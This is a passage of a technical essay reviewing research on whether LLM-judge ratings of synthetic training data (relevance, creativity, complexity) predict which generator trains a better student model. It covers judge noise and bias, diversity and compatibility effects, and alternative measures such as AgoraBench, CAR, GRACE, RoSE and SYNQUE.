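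Even good judges' ratings depend on how the question is formatted. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. On average, the judges' ratings were only 0.11 points away from human ratings on a 7-point scale. Yet changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Scores for two methods are therefore comparable only if the judge used the same prompt and scale for both.

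### What a reference answer changes

LLM scores can still distinguish answers clearly. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judge configurations grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 0.2%. The judges gave every blank answer sheet a zero and gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks.

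Lin then removed parts of the grading instructions for twelve of the questions. Reliability, the share of score variance that reflects the answers rather than the judges, was 0.880 with full instructions and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The score gap between good and bad answers mostly remained on a math question that the judges could solve themselves, but shrank by about two thirds on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer.

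However detailed the instructions were, the scores for the six essays on a question never differed by more than 4% of full marks, even with a 26-level rubric. No person graded the essays, so they may really have been equally good. But rating the creativity or complexity of a training question is more like grading an essay than checking a physics answer. A judge rating creativity has no official answer to consult, though it can compare a generated answer with its source passage.

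Written criteria can matter more on other tasks. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.666 to 0.638 without the reference answer, to 0.591 without the criteria and to 0.487 without either. Its agreement with itself over five attempts stayed at about 0.9, so a judge's scores can remain consistent even as they become less accurate.

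### More ratings reduce noise but not bias

Two methods can have similar averages because the judge's scores are noisy, because they are biased, or because the data are equally good. Noise is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose the scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.6$, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta = 0.10$ between two methods. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of questions it must score from each method is

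$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.36}{0.01} \approx 565$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Most teams can collect 565 ratings per method, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Detecting a gap of 0.02, like the one between the top two methods in the railway study, would take about 14,100 questions from each method, more than either produced.

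Scoring the same questions repeatedly is a poor substitute for scoring more of them. Judges vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 13.6% of single verdicts flipped when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was high. Suppose the variance of 0.36 above consists of 0.25 from differences between questions and 0.11 from variation between runs. Scoring each question ten times cuts the 0.11 to 0.011. The team then needs about 410 questions instead of 565, but it makes 4,100 judge calls per method.

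Scoring more questions doesn't change a style bonus like the one in the first section's example. Suppose method A's questions deserve an average score 0.10 higher than method B's, but the judge gives B a bonus of 0.15. B then appears ahead by 0.05.

| Questions scored per method | Standard error of the gap | B's false lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 565 | 0.036 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.019 | 2.6 |
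| 10,000 | 0.008 | 5.9 |

With 565 questions the team would probably call the result a tie. With 10,000 it would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured part of this problem with 350,000 judgments of chat systems. The two main terms in the error of a system's average score are

$$\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of test items and $n_j$ the number of judges. The first term comes from systems doing better on some items than on others, and it shrinks as a team adds items. The second comes from judges favoring different systems, and only more judges can shrink it. By Anand's estimate, even unlimited items would not let a single judge reliably detect gaps smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the set of questions. That panel included a deliberately weak judge,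 and current models disagreed relatively less. The limit may also be lower for data-generation methods that share a writer, as the railway methods did, because their outputs are more alike than those of different chat systems.

Adding judges helps only if their biases differ. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 84 cases where Jev gave a wrong score with high confidence. Three LLM judges from different companies gave the same wrong score 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. Rangel and Davalos found that the median score of their three best models agreed with human raters no better than the best model's score did.

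*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) reports examples of both noise and bias in judging a model that generates hints. A rubric judge could not detect a difference of 6.3 percentage points in how often two systems produced exactly the right hint, although a direct comparison of the same items easily detected it. In another test, two judge models gave higher scores to hints generated without access to the generator's memory (3.29 against 3.09 for one judge, 3.70 against 3.16 for the other), but human evaluators and automatic measures favored the hints written with memory.

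A uniformly strict judge doesn't change a ranking, because it lowers every method's average equally. But changing the judge between measurements can distort the ranking. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points on a scale of 1,000, or about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. A team that scored one method before such an update and another after it could see a gap five times as large as any in the railway ratings, even if the data were the same.

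### Do the remedies work?

One way to break ties is to use the judge's probabilities for each score instead of the number it prints. Suppose it gives one question a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and another question 90% and 10%. It would most likely print a 4 for both, but the *probability-weighted scores* are 4.4 and 4.1. Girrbach and colleagues found that these scores matched or beat ordinary 10-point ratings at choosing the better of two responses, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The weighted scores agreed with human and GPT-4 ratings about as well as the ordinary ones did. The method costs nothing extra, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also keeps any bias, since a judge biased toward polished writing will put more probability on high scores for it.

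Another version has the judge answer whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. It was also competitive at choosing between two responses, but it did much worse as a rating because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

*Pairwise comparison* avoids the scale by showing the judge two texts and asking which is better. Anand's measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently different judges would separate systems. With a 0-to-5 rubric, one current judge could reach at most 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the questions, no matter how many it scored. With pairwise comparison the limit was 0.986, although the test included only 11 systems. However, pairwise comparison introduces a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out but doubles the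 number of calls.

A team comparing data-generation methods could ask judges to compare pairs of questions written from the same passage. But Anand's figure measures agreement between judges, not their accuracy. If the judges all prefer polished questions, pairwise comparison will more decisively favor the method that produces them.

A third remedy is to *anchor* the scale by describing each level or giving examples of it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts with examples raised agreement with people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 (Krippendorff's alpha), but made no difference on sentiment, where agreement was already 0.96. Anand replaced a generic rubric with the original instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers. The share of score variance due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the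 number of judges needed for a reliable ranking fell from 18 to 3. Several things changed at once, so the gain may come more from the reference answers than from the scale.

Teams can also correct scores afterward, using a sample that people have scored. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set new boundaries between the levels, then measured agreement with human raters on the remaining essays. On their measure, 1 is perfect agreement and two humans reach 0.745. The average of the three best models reached only 0.621 after this correction. Essay length alone reached 0.688, and the models and length together reached 0.758. Much of the improvement came from adding length, which happened to correlate with human scores but may have little to do with the value of a training question. Stretching a compressed scale by applying the same straight-line correction to every score widens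 the gaps between the methods' averages but doesn't change their order.

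## What do relevance, creativity and complexity ratings leave out?

Even a judge that used its whole scale, made no random errors and gave no bonus for polish could lead the company to choose the wrong data-generation method. It would give every question about the repair manuals exactly the score the rubric calls for, but it would read each one without seeing the rest of the dataset, the student model or the task.

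### Nearly everything is relevant

Relevance is the easiest dimension to satisfy. *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,000 questions about 200 passages. The questions came from 14 model setups and the human-written originals. Three postgraduate students scored each question from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions, and the average relevance of each source fell between 2.955 and 3.000. Even the lowest-scoring source missed full marks on at most 4.5% of its relevance ratings. One of the models was BART-base, which has only 140 million parameters, so staying on topic was already easy for the generators of 2024.

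The small differences in relevance that remained were a poor guide to overall quality. GPT-4 prompted without examples had the second-lowest relevance of the 15 sources but the second-highest average over all seven dimensions. A question can also be relevant but unanswerable. "Who was a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Ögedei's wife?" got full marks for relevance, because the passage is about that text, but the lowest possible score for answerability.

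The sources' average ratings differed much more on whether the question fits the supplied answer, ranging from 2.157 to 2.772. This was the only dimension on which the fifth-best source was significantly better than the fifth-worst.

A relevance score is still useful for catching failures, such as MDCure's vaguest questions in the railway experiment. But once every method passes this check, the score can't rank them. Fu and colleagues suggest adding more demanding criteria, such as novelty and whether a question prompts deeper thinking. The railway rubric already included similar criteria, creativity and complexity, but they separated the three methods even less than relevance did.

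### One inventive question or a varied set?

A creativity score describes a single question, while a student model learns from thousands of them together. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, note that researchers often define quality for one example and then average it over the dataset:

$$Q(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} q(x)$$

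Here $D$ is the dataset, $n$ is its size and $q(x)$ is the score of example $x$. They find diversity hard to define in this way, because it depends on how similar the examples are to one another and how wide a range they cover.

An average of this kind does not measure repetition, as in the first section's example of a thousand near-copies. Repeating the single best question $n$ times gives the highest possible $Q(D)$, and the same is true of any item-level score averaged this way, including one for creativity.

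Suppose the repair manuals cover 20 topics, and the company has two sets of 100 questions. In each set, 60 questions score 4 for creativity and 40 score 3, and the scores on the other dimensions match too. Set A has five questions on every topic. Set B has 20 questions on each of five topics and none on the other 15.

Suppose also that the student model answers 30% of test questions correctly on a topic it has not trained on, and that each training question on the topic closes a fifth of the gap between its current accuracy and a maximum of 80%. The first question then raises accuracy from 30% to 40%, and the second raises it to 48%. Accuracy reaches about 64% after five questions and about 79% after 20.

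| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average creativity score | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Topics covered | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Accuracy on a test of all 20 topics | 64% | 42% |
| Accuracy on a test of Set B's five topics | 64% | 79% |

Set A is far better for a general search tool, but Set B is better for a company whose technicians ask only about those five topics. The ratings are correct in both cases but don't help with the choice. Counting topics would help only if the company knew which topics its users ask about.

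Some evidence supports the assumption that returns diminish within a topic. Havrilla and colleagues describe an experiment with a collection of more than 1,600 types of instruction. Training on more types improved results on new types, but using more than 64 examples of each type made little or no difference.

*BARE* (2025) measures quality and diversity separately. To measure the quality of a single entry, it mixes the synthetic entry with three real ones and checks whether GPT-4o can pick it out as the worst. To measure diversity, it converts every entry to a vector and compares the entries in pairs.

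### Does more varied data train a better model?

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the 20-topic example. GPT-4.1 wrote variants of seed problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The number of seeds varied, but the total number of problems stayed nearly constant. In a dataset of 7,000 problems including the seeds, for example, 70 seeds would get 99 variants each and 700 seeds would get nine each. Because the same model wrote all the variants, individual problems were probably about equally good whatever the number of seeds. The measured diversity of a dataset correlated with the performance of a small Llama model trained on it.

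In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the number of models that write the data. They took about 13,500 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of questions and tasks with human-written responses. In the single-source datasets, one Llama model responded to every prompt. In the multi-source datasets, that model and three others of similar size each responded to a quarter of the prompts.

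They then fine-tuned two Llama models on the results and measured how well each predicted unseen human-written responses, using *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
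|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| The model's own responses | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| Responses from four models of similar size | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| Human responses | 4.34 | 3.68 |

The smaller model became clearly worse at predicting human text when trained on its own responses, but better when trained on the mixture. The mixture also gave better results when the 70B model learned from smaller models (5.11 against 6.88, where lower is better) and from larger ones (4.86 against 5.71).

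The mixture could not have had a higher average rating than the best-rated model's responses alone. If the four models' responses averaged 4.2, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.9, the mixture would average 4.0, and a team choosing by rating would use only the first model's responses.

However, the experiment doesn't prove that variety was the cause. The single source was always a Llama model, so the benefit might come from adding Qwen's or Gemma's responses rather than from mixing. Training on responses from Qwen or Gemma alone would have tested this. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate diversity from the effect of combining different styles. The range of meanings in the tuned models' own output also stayed almost the same whatever the training data. The experiment measured whether a model's output narrows but didn't test its accuracy on questions, and a model can predict human text well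 without doing a task well.

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and repeated each training run ten times. Its system, Simula, has a model draw up a tree of topics and subtopics, then generates questions from points on the tree. The paper tested two ways of adding variety. The *global* version sampled from all levels of the tree to cover more of the subject. The *local* version used only broad topics but wrote several different scenarios for each combination of topics, and made half of them harder.

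Neither local nor global variety was reliable by itself. On multiple-choice questions about computer-security threats, results stopped improving earlier with local variety than with global variety. On law exam questions, global variety did no better than the plain baseline. Using both improved results on every dataset and at every size. Because the local version also raised difficulty, its contribution can't be attributed to variety alone.

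A rating can even rise as a dataset becomes more uniform. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated faulty answers to train classifiers that detect such faults. Pushing the generator harder toward a fault raised the judge's score for how clearly the answers showed it, but made the answers less coherent and more alike. Variety fell more across the set than within single answers. Across 112 training runs, higher judge scores were associated with worse classifiers. A combined measure of the judge's score, coherence and diversity correlated positively with classifier performance for all four kinds of fault, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49.

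Havrilla and colleagues conclude from the literature that diverse training data mainly helps a model with tasks unlike that data, and helps only up to a point with tasks that resemble it. In some of the studies they cover, more diverse data gave worse results. Raising quality tends to reduce diversity, because a strict filter removes unusual examples along with bad ones.

### When do harder questions help?

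Creativity ratings don't account for the rest of the dataset. Complexity ratings have a different problem, which is that a high score, even if correct, may mean the data will help one project and hurt another. Davidson and colleagues tested this by scoring every generated example for complexity and training on either the hardest 40% or the easiest 40%. They split the examples separately at each point on the topic tree so that both groups covered the same subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the *teacher*, wrote the questions and answers, and Gemma 3 4B, the student, was trained on them.

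| Task | Teacher's own accuracy | Which examples helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 88% | With 64,000 examples, the hard half gave 10% higher accuracy than the easy half |
| Computer-security threats | not given | Hard examples helped; adding more easy ones made almost no difference |
| Law exams (LEXam) | 57% | Only the easy half improved results as its size grew |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the law exam results arose because the teacher often got hard questions wrong. If a teacher answers 90% of easy questions correctly but only 45% of hard ones, most of its hard examples teach the student a mistake. The system's own checks rejected 61% of the generated law questions, compared with 2% to 9% for the math and security tasks, which is consistent with this explanation. But it is a hypothesis, and Davidson and colleagues did not repeat the law experiment with a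 stronger teacher.

An accurate judge would give wrong answers a low score for coherence and factuality, but the weighted average can hide this. With the weights Liu and colleagues used in *MDCure*, dropping from 5 to 1 on that dimension lowers the average by 4/9 of a point, and rising from 3 to 5 on complexity raises it by the same amount. A hard question with a wrong answer can therefore get the same average as a moderately hard question with a right one.

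Other work also finds a limit to the value of difficulty. Havrilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which a smaller set of complex instructions trained a better model than a larger set of simple ones with the same total amount of text. But they also cite work on math in which training on easier problems generalized as well as training on harder ones, and sometimes better.

Models can still recognize difficulty in at least some cases. Davidson and colleagues had Gemini score math problems that people had already sorted into five difficulty levels, and its scores rose with the human levels. The scoring method made a difference. Gemini scored the problems in small batches, with each problem appearing in several batches. The researchers then converted the scores into pairwise comparisons and used these to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from their game results.

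Davidson and colleagues took school and college exam questions in English, grouped them by score, and compared the groups with the questions' actual education levels. On their measure, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Scoring each question alone gave 0.27, and repeating that five times did not raise it. Scoring in batches of five, with five repeats, gave 0.42. A judge that sees several questions together can compare them with each other, which the judge in the railway experiment apparently could not do.

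But questions that are hard for humans may not be hard for a model, and the same scores were poor at predicting which exam questions Gemini itself would get wrong. Given one question Gemini missed and one it got right, the complexity score identifies which is which about 64% of the time in English and 57% in Nepali, compared with 50% for guessing. Davidson and colleagues ask of any such score, "difficult for whom and under what circumstances?" A training example should be hard enough to teach the student something and easy enough for the teacher to get right, but a rubric that defines complexity as critical thinking or synthesis doesn't take either model into account.

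### The same data can help one student and harm another

A fixed score ranks two datasets the same way for every student model. If each dataset is better for a different student, that ranking is wrong for one student, however accurate the judge. The *MDCure* results suggest that this matters in practice, since training on unfiltered pairs helped the smallest student model and harmed the largest.

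Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had several models write text with no prompt, only the marker that opens a document, and did not filter the text for quality. They then trained a student model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 5 million tokens from each source and tested it on general knowledge, reasoning, math and programming.

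| Source of the text | Relation to the student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | The student itself | Helped most |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Larger model of the same lineage | Second |
| Qwen3-8B | Larger and more capable, but trained differently | Third |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Similar size, different family | Weakest, and often harmful |

Choosing the most capable generator, Qwen3-8B, would have produced a worse student than training the student on its own output. Training on the same amount of text from a public collection left the student's math results flat or worse and steadily lowered its programming score, so the benefit of self-generated text didn't come simply from further training.

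To test whether text from the Qwen2.5 models is simply better, Alemohammad and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on text from Qwen2.5-0.5B. LLaMA did no better than when it trained on its own text, and it did worse on two reasoning tests, so the Qwen text was not better for every model. This reversed test is weaker evidence that each model learns best from its own text, because LLaMA gained little from any source and nothing in math.

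The idea that a student model learns best from text to which it already assigns high probability does not seem to explain the results either. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is higher for less probable text. At the temperature used in the comparison, the student's own text scored 9.10 and LLaMA's scored 9.01, but the student's own text improved its reasoning, while LLaMA's left it unchanged or worse. With LLaMA as the student, the scores were again close (8.88 for its own text and 8.93 for Qwen's), and the effects again differed.

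Similarity to the test didn't explain the gains either. Alemohammad and colleagues split the student's own text into samples that resembled GSM8K problems and samples that did not, and trained on each part separately. Both parts improved math performance by practically the same amount.

The researchers propose that a source is useful when its text reinforces abilities the student model already has, and that models closely related to the student are more likely to produce such text. They did not measure this directly, so the ranking is better established than their explanation for it. Some gains were also short-lived. For example, the best result in math came early in training and then faded.

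It is uncertain how far this applies to rubric scores. Alemohammad and colleagues collected no ratings, their main students had about a billion parameters or fewer, and text written without a prompt is very different from questions about a manual. If the likelihoods use natural logarithms, as is usual, 9.10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9,000, so much of the text must have been close to nonsense. A judge would probably have given text from every source low marks for coherence. Still, the experiment shows that two datasets can affect a student differently even when they score equally on several plausible measures.

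It also seems to conflict with Schaffelder and Gatt's finding that their smaller model got worse when trained on its own responses. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect, including prompts, temperature and test. Schaffelder and Gatt measured how well a model predicts human writing, while the other experiment measured accuracy on reasoning and programming. A model could get worse at the first and better at the second, in which case the value of the data would depend on the goal as well as the student.

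Even for a single student and a single task, the usefulness of training examples changes during training. Davidson and colleagues trained their student to match software flaws with standard categories. Its accuracy rose from 40% to about 65% over roughly 128,000 examples, then stopped improving. By then it had closed 83% of the gap to its teacher's 70%. Further examples of the same kind would have had the same ratings as the earlier ones, but the student had little left to learn from them.

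### What could a better rubric fix?

A team can close some of these gaps by changing its criteria. It can make relevance a pass-or-fail check and use the graded scale for properties on which generators still differ, such as whether the supplied answer fits the question. It can also require a correct answer before awarding points for complexity, so that difficulty no longer makes up for mistakes. Scoring questions in batches should make the complexity scores more consistent.

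A rubric can also partly account for the student. The team could show the judge questions that the student gets right and wrong, then ask whether a new question is slightly too hard for the student. Or the team could have the student attempt each question and record how often it succeeds, a measure that Havrilla and colleagues found in earlier work. Both methods give a score for each example, but the score is valid only for that student at that stage of training. Either method might miss the kind of compatibility that Alemohammad and colleagues describe, since it did not show up even in the student's own likelihoods.

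Rewording the criteria cannot make a score for a single question measure coverage, redundancy or the balance between topics. A judge could score each question against those already accepted, but then the same question would score high if it came first and low if it came last. A more practical option is to have the judge name each question's topic instead of grading it. In the invented example, both sets average 3.6, but counting the topic labels would show that one covers 20 topics and the other five.

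## Which other measures predict which generator trains the better model?

Some proxy measures use information that rubric ratings lack, such as how the student model responds to the data or what real examples of the task look like. Several studies have tested such measures on data from different models or prompts. One also published LLM-judge ratings, so readers can check how well those ratings alone predict the student model's performance.

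### AgoraBench: six generators in nine settings

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called AgoraBench and used it to compare six generators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. In math, code and instruction following, each generator wrote new problems with answers, answered existing problems, and improved existing examples. In each of these nine settings, the generators had the same prompt and starting data, and each produced 10,000 examples. Across these and follow-up experiments, the team generated 1.26 million examples and trained 99 student models.

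The student was Llama-3.1-8B, and the team measured its improvement as *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$PGR = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{reference} - \text{base}} \times 100$$

The base is the student before training, and the reference is Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. If the base scores 30, the reference 80 and the trained student 45, the PGR is 30%. A negative PGR means training lowered the student's score.

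A generator's own problem-solving ability poorly predicted how well its data trained the student. GPT-4o was the best generator on average, with a PGR of 29.5%. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 11.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 15.9%.

GPT-4o also rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues don't report how well these ratings predict PGR by themselves, but they publish both the ratings and the PGR values. The six generators form 15 pairs in each setting, or 135 in total, and the table shows how often the generator with the higher average rating also had the higher PGR.

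| Pairs compared | Right order | Tied rating | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| Instruction following | 38 | 1 | 6 |
| Code | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| All, ratings more than 0.10 apart | 82 | 0 | 26 |
| All, ratings at most 0.10 apart | 11 | 3 | 13 |

The ratings helped predict which generator trained the better model in math and instruction following, but in code they were no better than guessing. When Llama 8B wrote new coding problems, its answers got by far the lowest rating, 2.51, yet its data gave a PGR of 55.7%. The 405B model's answers got a rating of 3.74, and its data gave a PGR of 12.6%.

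The last two rows matter most for comparing similar methods. When two generators' ratings differed by 0.10 or less, the higher-rated one trained the better model less than half the time. The ratings of all three methods in the railway experiment fell within a range of 0.10. When the gap was larger, the higher-rated generator trained the better model about three quarters of the time. The pairs share generators and settings, so these counts carry less information than 135 independent comparisons would.

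Choosing the highest-rated generator in each of the nine settings would have found the best one in four. The chosen generators' average PGR would have been 27.2%, compared with 19.0% for choosing at random and 35.9% for always choosing the best. Using ratings from Prometheus 2, an open-weight judge, would have raised the average to 33.5%, but nearly all of that gain comes from one setting, in which Prometheus 2 rated GPT-4o's answers 3.49 and GPT-4o-mini's 3.46.

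These results probably overstate how well the ratings predict instruction-following performance, because LLM judges also graded the student models on those tests. Code and math tests have answers that a program can check.

Difficulty ratings were a worse predictor. GPT-4o rated Claude's new problems the hardest in all three domains, but Claude's data gave the second-lowest PGR in both math and code.

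### Do several measures together do better?

Kim and colleagues combined the ratings of response quality and difficulty with a reward model's scores, two measures of diversity, the student's perplexity on the responses and the generator's problem-solving ability. Many of these measures overlap, so the team used principal component analysis to replace them with a few combined ones.

When the team used five of these components to predict PGR, the components explained 32.5% of its variance. With 54 results, five predictors made of random numbers would explain about 9% on average. The paper reports that the five components explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR, but that figure is the share of variance in the measurements that the components retain.

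Even 32.5% may overstate how well the measures separate generators. Slightly more than half of the variation in PGR is between the nine settings. For example, writing new coding problems helped the student much more than improving old ones. A formula could predict some of the variation between settings without identifying the better generator within a setting. The team also fitted and evaluated the formula on the same 54 results.

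The ratings also don't account for how many examples a team can afford. In math and instruction following, 50,000 new examples from GPT-4o-mini trained a better student than 10,000 from GPT-4o and cost about 3.4 times less to generate.

### Measures that include the student

In an earlier study, *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared more generators and found stronger results for item-level scores. They had each generator answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small student models on the answers. Larger generators often produced worse students than smaller ones from the same family. For example, one 4-billion-parameter student had an average test score of 13.6 when trained on answers from Gemma 2 9B, but 12.1 when trained on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Repeating the training on four random samples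 of the instructions moved the student's score by at most 0.9, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain the 1.5-point gap.

Xu and colleagues suspected that the larger models' answers were harder for a small student to learn from. They proposed the *compatibility-adjusted reward* (CAR), which lowers a dataset's average reward score when the student finds the answers improbable:

$$CAR = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

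Here $r$ is the average score from a reward model, $L$ is the student's average loss on the answers before training, and $\beta$, set to 3, controls the penalty. Suppose one generator's answers have a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.5, and another's have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.3. Their adjusted rewards are 4.8 and 5.3, so the generator with the lower reward ranks higher.

The next table shows how well each measure ranked 19 generators, averaged over the five students.

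| Measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CAR, using the 27B reward model | 0.89 |
| 27B reward model alone | 0.87 |
| How little the instruction helps the student predict the answer | 0.84 |
| 8B Skywork reward model alone | 0.80 |
| Answer length | 0.59 |
| 8B ArmoRM reward model alone | 0.57 |
| Student's perplexity on the answer | 0.43 |

The choice of reward model mattered much more than adjusting for the student. The paper's best reward model already ranked the generators well without the adjustment, even though the paper calls existing measures inadequate. The adjustment raised that model's average correlation by only 0.02. With the 8B Skywork model, it lowered the average correlation from 0.804 to 0.798, although the paper reports an improvement.

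As in some of the *MDCure* tests, LLMs graded the student models, so part of the correlation may come from a style that both the reward models and the graders favor. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly as a generator because its answers were shorter and the graders favored longer ones. The high correlations may not hold on tests with objectively correct answers, and the team did not study math or complex reasoning separately.

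*GRACE* uses the student's *gradients* to measure its response to the data in more detail. An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the student's parameters. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, compute gradients on a small sample of each generator's answers and split the sample into parts. The score rises when examples in one part would make large changes in directions that are rare in the others. A low score indicates that the examples change the student in consistent directions without being too narrow.

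The tests of GRACE used two sets of math problems, 15 generators, and students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its rank correlation with student accuracy reached 0.86. Choosing a generator by GRACE instead of by math performance raised the student's performance by up to 7.4%. The sample was 60 times smaller than the full training set, but a team needs access to the student's parameters to compute the gradients.

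The same experiments show that high diversity alone does not guarantee good training data. The answers that the untrained student generated for its own training had the highest gradient diversity score of any generator's, because they were close to random, but a student trained on them got only 4% of the problems right.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes a simpler measure of a similar balance. The student assigns each token in an answer a probability, which determines the token's rank among all possible next tokens and its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability. The measure divides the average rank by the average surprisal, and lower is better. A token that the student ranks second, with a surprisal of 2, has a ratio of 1. One that it ranks 50th, with a surprisal of 6, has a ratio of about 8. The best answers on this measure contain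 tokens to which the student gives a low probability but still ranks near the top. The measure may avoid the weakness of average likelihood, which did not predict usefulness in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues.

### Testing each generator on the others' data

All of these measures look at the data or at the student before training. Another option is to train a small student and test it on synthetic data, which saves people from having to label a test set. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, developed a round-robin version of this for text classification:

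1. Every generator writes labelled examples for the same task.
2. The team trains a small classifier on one generator's examples.
3. It tests that classifier on the examples from each of the other generators.
4. The average result is the first generator's RoSE score, and the team repeats the process for the others.

This invented example uses F1 scores for three generators to show the arithmetic. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

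| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | RoSE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 84 | – | 76 | 80 |
| C | 62 | 66 | – | 64 |

The team would choose generator B, because data that prepare a classifier for several other generators' examples should also prepare it for real ones.

Cegin and colleagues compared six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks (sentiment, topic and intent) in 11 languages, giving 33 cases. They then tested the same classifiers on human-labelled text to find which generator was actually best in each case. RoSE identified the best generator in 20 cases, compared with 12 for always choosing the largest model, 7 for the best measure of diversity and 5 for random choice.

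When RoSE picked the wrong generator, its choice was usually almost as good as the best one. On average, classifiers trained on data from the generators it chose scored 0.76 points below those trained on the best generator's data. For the second-best approach, choosing the largest model, the gap was 2.52 points. With that model removed from the comparison, the gap grew to 1.26 points for RoSE and 3.62 for the next-best measure.

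RoSE's average correlation with the classifiers' real results was about 0.6, while the simpler measures had weak or unstable correlations. Those measures covered vocabulary, diversity and how neatly the examples grouped by label. The study didn't compare RoSE with LLM-judge ratings, so it doesn't show which predicts the results better.

RoSE removes the need for a human-labelled test set but still requires training. The team trained each classifier ten times to average out luck, for a total of 60 runs per combination of task and language. This is practical with a small classifier and about 100 examples per label, but it would take a lot of compute with a large student like those in the *MDCure* experiments.

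RoSE also depends on a few human examples. In the main experiment, every generator's prompt included ten. Without them, the classifiers' F1 scores on real data fell by 8.45 points on average, and three of the simpler measures became better than RoSE at choosing a generator. This may be because the examples make the synthetic test sets resemble real text. Without them, a generator may score high only because it writes like the other generators.

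That could be a problem for the company with the repair manuals. Suppose five of its six methods write polished questions and the sixth writes in the technicians' terse style. A search model trained on the terse questions might do badly on the other five test sets, even if it worked best for the technicians.

### Comparing the data with a few real examples

A team with some real inputs, even unlabelled ones, can compare the synthetic data with them directly. In *SYNQUE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested several ways to do this by ranking synthetic datasets for four tasks: classifying the sentiment of financial tweets, turning questions into database queries, classifying images and navigating websites. Most of the datasets came from different prompts and models. To get the true ranking, Chen and Zhong trained a student model on each dataset.

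Most of the measures first convert every example to a vector. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), for instance, compares average similarities:

$$MMD^2 = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

The three terms are the average similarity among real examples, among synthetic examples, and between the two groups. With values of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, the discrepancy is 0.30. If the similarity between the groups were 0.62, the discrepancy would be 0.06, so the synthetic data would match the real data much more closely.

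Chen and Zhong also introduced LENS, which uses language models for the comparison. It works as follows:

1. A reasoning model reads samples of real and synthetic inputs and describes up to ten similarities and differences.
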